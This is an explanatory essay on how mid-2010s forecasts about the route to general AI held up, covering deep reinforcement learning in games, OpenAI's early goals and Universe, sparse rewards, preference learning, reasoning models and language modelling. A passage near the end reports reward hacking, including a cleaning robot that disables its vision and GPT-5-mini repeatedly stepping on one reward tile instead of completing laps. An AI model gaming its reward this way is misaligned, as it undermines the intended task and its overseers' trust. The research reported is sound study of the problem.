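# How well mid-2010s expectations about the path to advanced AI held up

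## What was being forecast, and the terms needed to judge it

Between about 2013 and 2017, AI researchers and laboratories made many public predictions about which technologies would matter most, what machines would be able to do next, and when a machine might match people in all areas. Some researchers gave dates in surveys of the field. By December 2026, the oldest of these predictions were more than a decade old, and many could be checked against events.

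Most of the expectations concern the path to general AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Writers set different thresholds for it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, meant a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance". When it launched as a non-profit laboratory, OpenAI (2015) wrote of human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". A few years later two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, defined AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that reasons as well as people but cannot do physical tasks might meet the first definition but not the last, since a lot of paid work is manual.

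### AI between 2013 and 2017

The optimism of these years rested on deep learning. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Deep learning means training a network with many layers. To teach one to recognise dogs, engineers show it a photograph, compare its answer with the correct one, and nudge every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this millions of times, without ever writing a description of what a dog looks like.

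Deep learning was decades old and out of fashion when it won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. A University of Toronto team got 16.4% wrong with a deep network, against 27.0% for a team from Oxford, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Toronto's was the only deep learning entry that year. By 2014 nearly every entry used the method, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), while a trained person gets about 5% wrong. The organisers then retired the classification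 contest.

That network could only sort photographs. Speech recognition and translation each needed a different network, and OpenAI described the systems of 2015 as having "impressive but narrow capabilities". Even where one method worked on many tasks, engineers trained a new copy for each. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had shown programs learning dozens of Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen, but skill at one game did not help a program learn the next. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a single untrained system that researchers copied, training each copy on its own game.

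Go came next. In this board game, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul. Silver and Hassabis (2016) had described the program's training in *AlphaGo* two months before the match. That training illustrates two ways for a machine to learn.

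Supervised learning is training on examples that come with the right answer. AlphaGo's first network studied 30 million moves from games between human experts and learned to predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44%. Reinforcement learning is trial and error in pursuit of a reward. AlphaGo played thousands of games between versions of its own network, a method called self-play, and the training gradually favoured the choices that led to wins. A second network then learned from the self-play games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, the program searched ahead by simulating possible continuations. The first network narrowed down which moves to consider, and the second judged positions so that the search could stop early.

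A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. After "she poured the tea into a", it gives "cup" a high probability and "cloud" a low one. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The Atari programs were agents, since each one repeatedly chose a joystick move based on the current screen. In 2016, language models and agents were largely separate lines of work, and OpenAI planned to build agents.

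### OpenAI's technical goals of June 2016

On 20 June 2016 OpenAI (2016) published a short page, *OpenAI technical goals*, under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It is about as compact a statement of the period's expectations as exists. The four goals were:

1. Measure progress. The founders wanted a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves what its user intends in a wide range of environments. They planned to assemble it from OpenAI Gym, their collection of test environments, and to include games, robotics and language tasks. All the environments would share one format for what the agent observes and does, so that a single agent could attempt the lot.
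2. Build a household robot. OpenAI would take an existing robot and get it to do basic housework. Techniques already existed for specific tasks; the founders believed that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose machine.
3. Build an agent with useful understanding of language. A user would describe a complex task in words, and the agent would carry it out, asking for clarification if the request was ambiguous.
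4. Solve a wide variety of games using a single agent. This meant every game in the initial metric, and the founders thought it would take significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models (networks that produce new data resembling the data they learned from).

The robot and the games were partly means to an end. The founders wrote that they wanted "to develop general learning algorithms in the process", and they expected progress on any one project to help the others.

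They were less sure how to make progress on language. They saw promising supervised methods for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but none for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. For those tasks, they expected "to develop new learning algorithms and paradigms." They said something similar about the whole effort: "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal."

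The page contains no dates. It lists language between housework and games as one thing an agent needs, and doesn't single it out as the main path to general AI. In 2023, AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* found that text generation and coding had exceeded the expectations of researchers surveyed in 2016, the same year as the page, while game playing and robotics had fallen short.

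### Pathway, milestone and timeline forecasts

OpenAI's list is in effect a pathway forecast, a prediction of which technology or method will lead to general AI and in what order the steps will come. A milestone forecast gives a date for one stated task. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) discusses an example from the 2016 survey, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2026 a program could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. A timeline forecast gives a date for general AI or something close to it. The same survey's combined answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI, which it called high-level machine intelligence, within 45 years.

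There is some reason to expect pathway forecasts to do worst. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, argued that it is probably easier to forecast what technology will be able to do than which technical solution will do it, because economic and other incentives push harder towards the capability than towards any particular means (Muehlhauser 2016). For example, many people will pay for cheaper computation, but few of them care how the chip works.

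Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes only money and many hours of competent work, from "insight", which takes an idea nobody has had yet. People can estimate fairly well when grind will achieve a goal, such as finishing a video game, but they mostly cannot estimate when an insight will come. A forecaster who extrapolates steady progress therefore has to show first that no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skip this step. OpenAI's founders did address the question, saying that new ideas were needed, and they gave no date.

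Forecasts about Go show that a prediction can be right about the outcome but wrong about how it will be reached. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, predicted a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years. At the time, the best programs could not beat good human players. Hsu proposed using brute force, which had worked for chess and which he described as the "substitution of search for judgment". A brute-force program looks a fixed number of moves ahead in every variation and makes up for its crude evaluation of the resulting positions by examining a very large number of them. Because Go offers nearly ten times as many choices per turn as chess, Hsu proposed shortcuts for discarding unpromising lines and for reusing calculations from one part of the board. He also proposed hardware that would search more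 than 100 trillion positions a second, at least a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

Hsu's forecast was excellent on timing but wrong about the method. AlphaGo beat Lee about a year and a half before Hsu's decade was up. But Hsu expected the win to come from faster search chips, and anyone who had acted on his whole forecast would have spent those years designing them. According to Silver and Hassabis, Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's strength came from judgment, which it had learned from human games and from self-play.

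Other forecasts were closer about the method. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) expected programs using Monte Carlo tree search, with "a dash of knowledge" added, to eventually equal the human grandmasters. Such a program plays out many random games from a position and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, so a move that wins 73% of those games looks better than one that wins 54%. AlphaGo did use this kind of search, but with much more knowledge than they had suggested. They gave no date for their prediction. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best programs of this type, reluctantly estimated in 2014 that it would take maybe ten years, but it took less than two.

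Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* credits AlphaGo's success to known neural-network and machine-learning methods, superb engineering and powerful but fairly standard hardware, and finds no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in it. That may understate the work of combining them. But if it is even roughly right, Go specialists could not tell two years ahead whether their problem needed a new insight or just hard work with known methods, and general AI is a much less well-defined problem than Go.

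### Judging forecasts in hindsight

People remember the forecasts that make good stories. When AlphaGo appeared, Smithsonian Magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* repeated a 1997 remark by the astrophysicist Piet Hut that the feat might be a hundred years off. Hut was a Go enthusiast, not a Go programmer. Hsu's forecast, which got the timing right, makes a less interesting story.

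The same thing happened to the AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, which have a reputation for wild optimism. In a second study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original forecasts and found that some deserve it. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and was off by thirty years. But Simon's most quoted line, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face service. The most extravagant forecast, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, reached the public through a 1970 Life magazine article that attributed it to Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got at least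 one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Muehlhauser found a subtler bias in the collections of old forecasts used to judge the field's record. About 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers on AI offered no forecast at all, and researchers who expected slow progress may have been less inclined to write one down. Surveys reduce this problem because they ask optimists and doubters alike. The published pathway forecasts of 2013 to 2017 have no such remedy, so the most outspoken forecasters probably count for too much.

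Press reports can also introduce errors quickly. On the day OpenAI published its goals, Vanian (2016) reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve* that the laboratory was creating an "off-the-shelf" robot for others to manufacture. OpenAI had written that it would use a robot already on the market and work on the learning algorithms. Someone scoring the goal from the press report would check whether OpenAI ever designed a robot, which it had not proposed to do.

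Vague wording causes trouble even for a forecaster marking his own work in good faith. Brundage had published a set of predictions for 2017, with probabilities, precisely so that he could check them at the end of the year. He had given a 70% chance to something "really impressive" in transfer learning, which means carrying over what a system learned on one task to another. At the end of the year he had to ask a specialist whether anything qualified, and counted the forecast as a miss. He had also expected deep learning to make progress in the strategy game StarCraft, and had mentioned a top-three place in an annual tournament. A deep learning program came fourth. Brundage marked this one wrong as well, while admitting that a looser reading would have made it right. (His overall Brier score, a measure of how far stated probabilities fall from what happened, was slightly better than chance.)

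Brundage's Atari forecast was numerical but still left room for interpretation. He predicted that the best median score across the games would fall between 300% and 500%, where 100% is a professional tester's score. One system reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems had. Among systems with resources comparable to those earlier ones, the highest score he could find was 223%. Whether the forecast was true therefore depended on whether computing power was limited, which he had not specified. He judged the forecast as worded and called it true.

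The same is largely true of the survey's Atari question, even though it looks precise. In 2020, DeepMind announced that a program had passed the human baseline on 57 games. Grace had to decide whether 57 games were enough to count as "all" when there are hundreds, whether testers with about two hours' practice were a fair standard, what counted as game-specific knowledge, and whether anything else was wrong with the result. She concluded that the milestone had more likely than not become feasible.

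Laboratories' plans are hard to judge as predictions. Armstrong and Sotala class a plan as a conditional prediction: if someone carries it out, it will succeed. But a laboratory can sensibly pursue a plan that it thinks will probably fail. OpenAI's founders may have thought a household robot unlikely and still worth trying because, as they wrote, robotics is "a good testbed for many challenges in AI". They attached no probabilities, and warned that "the details may change". If a laboratory later drops a project, that alone does not show that the project was off the path to general AI; money, staff or a better opportunity elsewhere could explain it. Success is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory can help to bring about what it predicts. OpenAI quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay to this effect on an early mission page ("The best way to predict the future is to invent it"), and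 its donors had pledged $1 billion, which gave it some means to do so.

The closest thing to a checkable prediction in the 2016 goals is the remark that conversation and complex instructions would need new learning algorithms and paradigms. Whether it was right depends on what counts as new. The systems that eventually held conversations began as language models, which predict the next piece of text. That idea was already old by 2016, but engineers trained these models at a scale nobody had tried. People who consider this a new paradigm will say the founders were right, while those who consider it a familiar method with far more data and computing power will say the founders already had the main idea and did not recognise it.

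## Deep reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds

For several years after 2013, many researchers who wanted to build general AI worked on games. Games provide a clear score and unlimited practice, and nobody gets hurt when the program plays badly. These researchers hoped that a method that could learn one game after another from scratch could also learn almost anything else.

### Learning from a score

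In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven Atari games. Each network received the screen image, the score, the list of possible actions and a signal when the game ended. An image classifier is given the correct answers during training, but these networks had to learn only from changes in the score, which sometimes came thousands of steps after the move responsible.

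Q-learning, the method they adapted, copes with the delay by turning the problem into one of prediction. For a situation s and an action a, the program estimates a number Q(s, a): the total future reward it can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are good, playing well is just a matter of picking the action with the highest number. To improve them, the program compares each estimate with what it finds one step later:

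Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received immediately after the action, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learning rate α controls how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose the program estimates the value of "move left" at 2.0. It moves left, scores 1 point and reaches a situation where the best action has a value of 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate of its value is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. With α at 0.1, the program moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards 3.7, from 2.0 to 2.17.

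Repeating this step passes credit back to earlier moments. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the estimate rises first for the instant before a brick breaks. Next time, the estimate for the instant before that also rises, because it leads to one that now has a high value. Eventually the credit reaches the moment when the paddle hits the ball.

There are too many possible screens to store a separate estimate for each, so Mnih and colleagues had a deep network compute the estimates from the last four frames. They adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′). To find better moves than the ones it already rated highest, the program chose every move at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random moves to 10%.

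Another difficulty was that a network can get stuck or become unstable if it trains on frames in order, because consecutive frames look almost the same. The program therefore stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them. When DeepMind switched this off in a later version, performance fell severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

The 2013 scores were uneven:

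| Game | Random play | Network (average) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The networks beat the expert at three games and lost badly at three others. Mnih and colleagues attributed the losses to the need for a strategy "that extends over long time scales". The human scores followed about two hours of practice per game, while each network trained on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games, with results comparable overall to a professional tester's.

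### Self-play

In self-play, a program such as AlphaGo trains against versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, whereas an Atari game stays equally hard however good the player gets. A program that only ever faces its latest version can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat one while forgetting how to beat another, so developers often include older versions among its opponents.

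The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. Like the original, it used its network to guide a search before each move, and the search usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

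*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero played five million games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It took three days on a smaller computer, while the original had needed months, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that reinforcement learning programs could do much better than those relying on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

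AlphaZero followed within months, applying one design to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). So the method carried over from one board game to another, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

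### The case for games as a path to general AI

The clearest statement of the case is in private emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit by Elon Musk. On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman a progress report with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI", in which he gave two reasons for this view.

One argument for self-play was that opponents of equal ability always provide the right level of difficulty. Sutskever wrote that a group of children find each other challenging, and so would a group of superintelligences, so the way to win is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". The other argument was that self-play produces "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

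Sutskever still held a similar view a month later, when he wrote to a major donor that, given enough computing power, he expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI within two to four years by experimenting in a "competitive multiagent simulation". He had some reason to sound optimistic to a donor, but he wasn't writing for the public, and OpenAI's research plans fit what he wrote.

AlphaGo Zero soon supported the claim about getting something out of nothing, at least for Go. The claim about unbounded intelligence needs a further assumption, that getting better at beating an opponent means getting better at other things. A Go program can get better only at Go, whereas children who compete also talk, bargain and learn about the world they share. OpenAI hoped that richer worlds would require richer abilities, and the June email mentions agents that were supposed to invent a language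 by interacting with each other. Sutskever reported that they were "doing 'stuff,'" but it was a work in progress.

OpenAI had already begun to build a richer world with Universe, released on 5 December 2016. The software lets a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the goal was a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, "which would be a major step towards general intelligence".

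The first release included Atari games, 1,000 Flash games (only 100 of which had a reward) and 80 small browser tasks. The browser tasks ranged in difficulty from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI was also working on realistic websites, including one where the agent had to search for a flight. It hoped that agents would later manage people's email and calendars.

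OpenAI blamed the narrowness of existing systems on how researchers trained them. Each agent started from nothing and had to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until it found something that worked, and it carried none of that experience over to the next task. OpenAI meant Universe to fix this by training agents on a variety of tasks. Brockman said in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that an agent good at a rich enough set of tasks "has to have learned something general".

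Emma Brunskill, then a reinforcement learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, found Universe exciting but doubted in the same article that it would lead to full general AI. Trial and error requires many errors, which are harmless in a Flash game but unacceptable in a school. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she said.

In issue 19 of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, concluded from the effort the lab had put into Universe that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He was right about computation, but the next big advance came from training networks to predict the next word in a huge static dataset of internet text.

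### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Self-play later succeeded in much harder games, such as Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program chose an action roughly 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

Sutskever's short-term forecasts for the game were fairly accurate. In June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version in a month. It took two months, and the program beat the world's best players on 11 August. In the meantime, the team found that people could beat it "by playing weirdly".

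No program beat the world champions at the full game of Dota 2 until 13 April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat Team OG by two games to none. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), it had trained over ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It lost to twenty-nine teams but won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though its opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

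OpenAI Five won under restrictions. It could play with or against only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, and its item purchases followed simple hand-written rules. It also received the state of the game as lists of numbers rather than images, because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training many times.

In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top level in StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and hundreds of units. It ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. DeepMind trained a league of agents, including some trained to beat particular others. AlphaStar also relied more on human data than AlphaGo Zero had. Berner and colleagues noted that its training used statistics from human games for decisions such as what to build first.

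### What did not transfer

The period's expectations about games held up well. But Universe's goal was an agent that applied its skill to new tasks, and none of these programs did that. AlphaGo was as limited in this respect as the Atari networks. OpenAI said when it launched Universe that nobody could explain the rules of another board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play.

Skill did not carry over smoothly even between versions of the same game. Dota 2's publisher changes the rules from time to time, and OpenAI kept altering its program. To avoid retraining from the beginning, the engineers developed techniques they called surgery, which adapted the old network to the new conditions, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. Surgery saved a great deal of time, but a fresh network trained under the final rules won over 98% of its games against the one that had been repeatedly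 adapted.

OpenAI knew that transfer was the weak point. In the same June 2017 email where he called self-play a key path to AGI, Sutskever wrote of the effort to get agents to learn new games quickly, "Fundamentally, we're not where we want to be."

Berner and colleagues expected their methods to solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That would be an impressive range of games, but it excludes nearly everything people are paid to do, because work such as a law firm's can't be simulated at that scale.

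The algorithms and engineering transferred to new problems much better than the trained networks did. OpenAI also used its Dota training platform to train a robot hand. It later used Proximal Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, to help train InstructGPT, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

### The sparse-reward problem

Deep reinforcement learning struggled outside games partly because rewards can be too rare to find by chance. A task on a website might require twelve correct choices in a row, with ten possible actions each time and a reward only at the end. A program that acts at random would succeed, on average, once in 10^12 tries, which would take about 32 years at 1,000 tries a second. It would learn nothing until the first success, because every failure earns the same reward of zero. A single Universe agent acting 60 times a second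 would need a fifth of a second per try, so 10^12 tries would take more than 6,000 years.

Now suppose the program starts with a model that is already right 80% of the time at each step. Its chance of getting all twelve right is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so it succeeds about once in 15 tries and can learn from those successes. Even a model that is right only 30% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 1.9 million tries, which takes half an hour at the original speed.

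Real tasks are messier than this. They can often be finished in more than one way, and people recover from mistakes, but a program that can click anywhere on a screen has far more than ten options. The gap is between decades and minutes, so the exact figures don't matter much.

Sparse rewards were already a known problem in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through a long series of jumps and ladders before scoring, so random play almost never earns a point. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got substantially better results in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the program from game states that human players had reached. Some of those states were close enough to a reward for random exploration to find it.

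AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random moves, even though the game gives only one reward, at the end. Self-play helps because one player wins even when both are equally bad, so the program gets a useful signal from its first game. A program learning to book flights doesn't have this advantage, because if it starts out incompetent, it will most likely fail in all of its first thousand attempts.

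For Dota 2, OpenAI gave the program rewards during the game as well as for winning. The team chose them using its own knowledge of the game, with 5 points for a win, small amounts for collecting gold and a penalty for dying. In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only winning. The program learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, which again suggests that self-play makes infrequent rewards less of a problem.

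In early tests of Universe, reinforcement learning worked on several racing games, and an agent learned a fast version of Pong within an hour, scoring 17 when people managed −11. On some browser tasks, reinforcement learning failed because the agent could not find the reward by exploring. OpenAI solved those tasks by training the agent to copy recordings of people doing them. It also described copying people first and then switching to reinforcement learning as an extremely useful way to begin. AlphaGo had followed the same sequence, and today's language models follow it on a much larger scale. OpenAI had this method in 2016, but it had very little human behaviour to copy compared with the text on the internet.

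### Karpathy's verdict

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, worked on the part of Universe that dealt with web pages. In an October 2025 interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*), he called the focus on games "a misstep" that OpenAI had shared. He remembered being suspicious of games even then, because he wanted something more like an accountant and "just didn't see how games add up to it".

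He was just as critical of Universe's browser tasks, calling the project "way too early, so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". An agent pressing keys and clicking at random finds too few rewards to learn from, however much computing power it uses. The project lacked a network that already represented the world in a useful way. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, he said, and "you have to get the language model first".

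OpenAI's own 2016 account supports the technical part of what he said, since it reports the same exploration failures and the same need for human examples, and so does the sparse-reward arithmetic. His memory of having doubted the project deserves some caution because the project failed.

"Misstep" fairly describes the expected path, but it seems too harsh for the research itself. OpenAI learned from its work on games how to run reinforcement learning on thousands of processors at once, and the work produced methods that were later needed for language models. It is hard to know whether those methods would have arrived as quickly without that work.

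### Reinforcement learning on top of language models

One can reply to Karpathy that reinforcement learning came back, and he largely accepts this. He describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict internet text, as a way to reach "a starting point where we can do things like reinforcement learning". If so, the forecasters of 2016 had a useful method but put it at the wrong stage.

Reinforcement learning returned first through training on human preferences, a method that also began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that nobody can write down as a score. For example, most people can recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to specify one in terms of joint angles.

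They showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives the two clips total rewards of R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

With totals of 3 and 1, for instance, the probability is 88%. Whenever the person's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more likely. Meanwhile, the agent practises with the reward model's output as its score, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about an hour of human time. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

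Developers later applied the same procedure to language models. People compare two answers to a question, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This could hardly have worked on an untrained network, because people would have no reason to prefer one string of random letters to another.

Reinforcement learning took on a bigger role with reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and then DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In training, the model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check marks each result, for example by comparing it with a known answer or running the code. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct results more likely. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes such models as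 "trained fundamentally via RL".

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can check reliably and with little computation whether an attempt succeeded. The games researchers were right that reinforcement learning is very powerful under those conditions. They had less to say about where to find such conditions outside games, and about how a program would get good enough to succeed occasionally, a problem that pretraining solved.

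Computer-using agents look at a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse, which is what OpenAI built Universe to train agents to do. They start from a model that can already interpret terms such as "departure date", whereas OpenAI had planned to develop these abilities in a different order.

Sutskever's more specific forecast has held up less well. He singled out self-play between competing agents, but reasoning models mostly learn from problems with checkable answers. They face no opponent that improves along with them, so their training doesn't automatically keep producing suitably hard problems, as he had imagined it would.

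It is hard to establish how much of the training effort now goes into reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Sutskever said that companies were spending more computing power on it than on pretraining, but he based this on what people were saying on Twitter, which is weak evidence even from someone so well placed. He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses. This is plausible because a model in pretraining gets a correction at every word, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Even if reinforcement learning does take up most of the computing power, it may not account for most of what a model can do.

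Safety researchers of the period also tended to assume that advanced AI would be a reinforcement learning agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cited the method's growing promise as a reason for the work and illustrated its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) soon reported real cases among agents trained with reward models. Reward hacking also occurs in language models, in almost the same form. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on text versions of small grid worlds that DeepMind had built in 2017 to test game-playing agents. In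 one, the agent earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles and is supposed to follow them round a track. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off a single tile, partly because the instructions did not state the goal. Telling another model to complete laps raised its score on the intended task from −9 to 22, where the maximum is about 45, but a third model worked out what to do without being told. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the reward, the gap between the reward and the intended result grew. The wet mop example has held up less well, because a language model has already learned about electricity from text before it acts.

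### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field still hasn't taken up its central idea. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Sutton developed the argument further in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview about the company he founded with Javed, a former student.

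His main complaint is that language models stop learning. A model may go through a lot of reinforcement learning before its release, but after that "the weights never change". It can use what a user has told it in the current conversation, but it does not build new concepts from its work as a person in a new job does. Javed acknowledged that the coding company Cursor is a partial exception, because it updates its autocomplete model using data from its users. But each update pools many people's data, so no one can teach their own copy something specific.

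This rests on what the two call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No training set can cover such a world, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton considers it a "big mistake" to make up for the shortage of human text with artificial data, because someone has to decide which data are worth generating, and any simulation is tiny compared with the real world.

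In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He now says that language models fit this lesson because they turned huge amounts of computation into ability. But he also expects them to become a cautionary example, because he thinks their dependence on a finite stock of human writing will eventually hold them back.

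Sutton's interviewers raised two good objections. They first pointed out that self-driving car companies have trained their systems largely in simulation, which seems to have worked. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to build those simulations and keep correcting them, and that an agent should learn its own model of the world instead. The interviewers also pointed out that nobody learns to build a rocket by trial and error, because people go to school and learn what others have worked out over thousands of years. Sutton didn't really dispute this. He said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that he objects to systems that have only prior knowledge.

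Karpathy's disagreement is more fundamental. Sutton takes animals as his inspiration, but Karpathy doubts that they learn from scratch. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built in the ability. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, so he regards training models to imitate internet text as the practical substitute, a "crappy evolution" that gives reinforcement learning a starting point.

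The order that worked was training on text first and rewards afterwards. In Karpathy's view this was close to unavoidable, while in Sutton's it was a productive shortcut whose limits have yet to show. A technical obstacle to Sutton's approach is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that updates after every new experience tends to lose what it had already learned. He proposes letting each weight learn at its own speed, so that most barely change, and continually adding random units that can be used for new knowledge. He hopes to have far better methods of this kind within a couple of years.

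## Language modelling

The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 developed from networks trained to predict the next word. In 2016, most people who trained such networks wanted better speech recognition or translation. Few described the work as a path to general AI, and it received far less publicity than AlphaGo.

### The next-word objective

Multiplying together the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive word gives the probability of a whole text:

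p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss per word:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. The loss for a word is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls.

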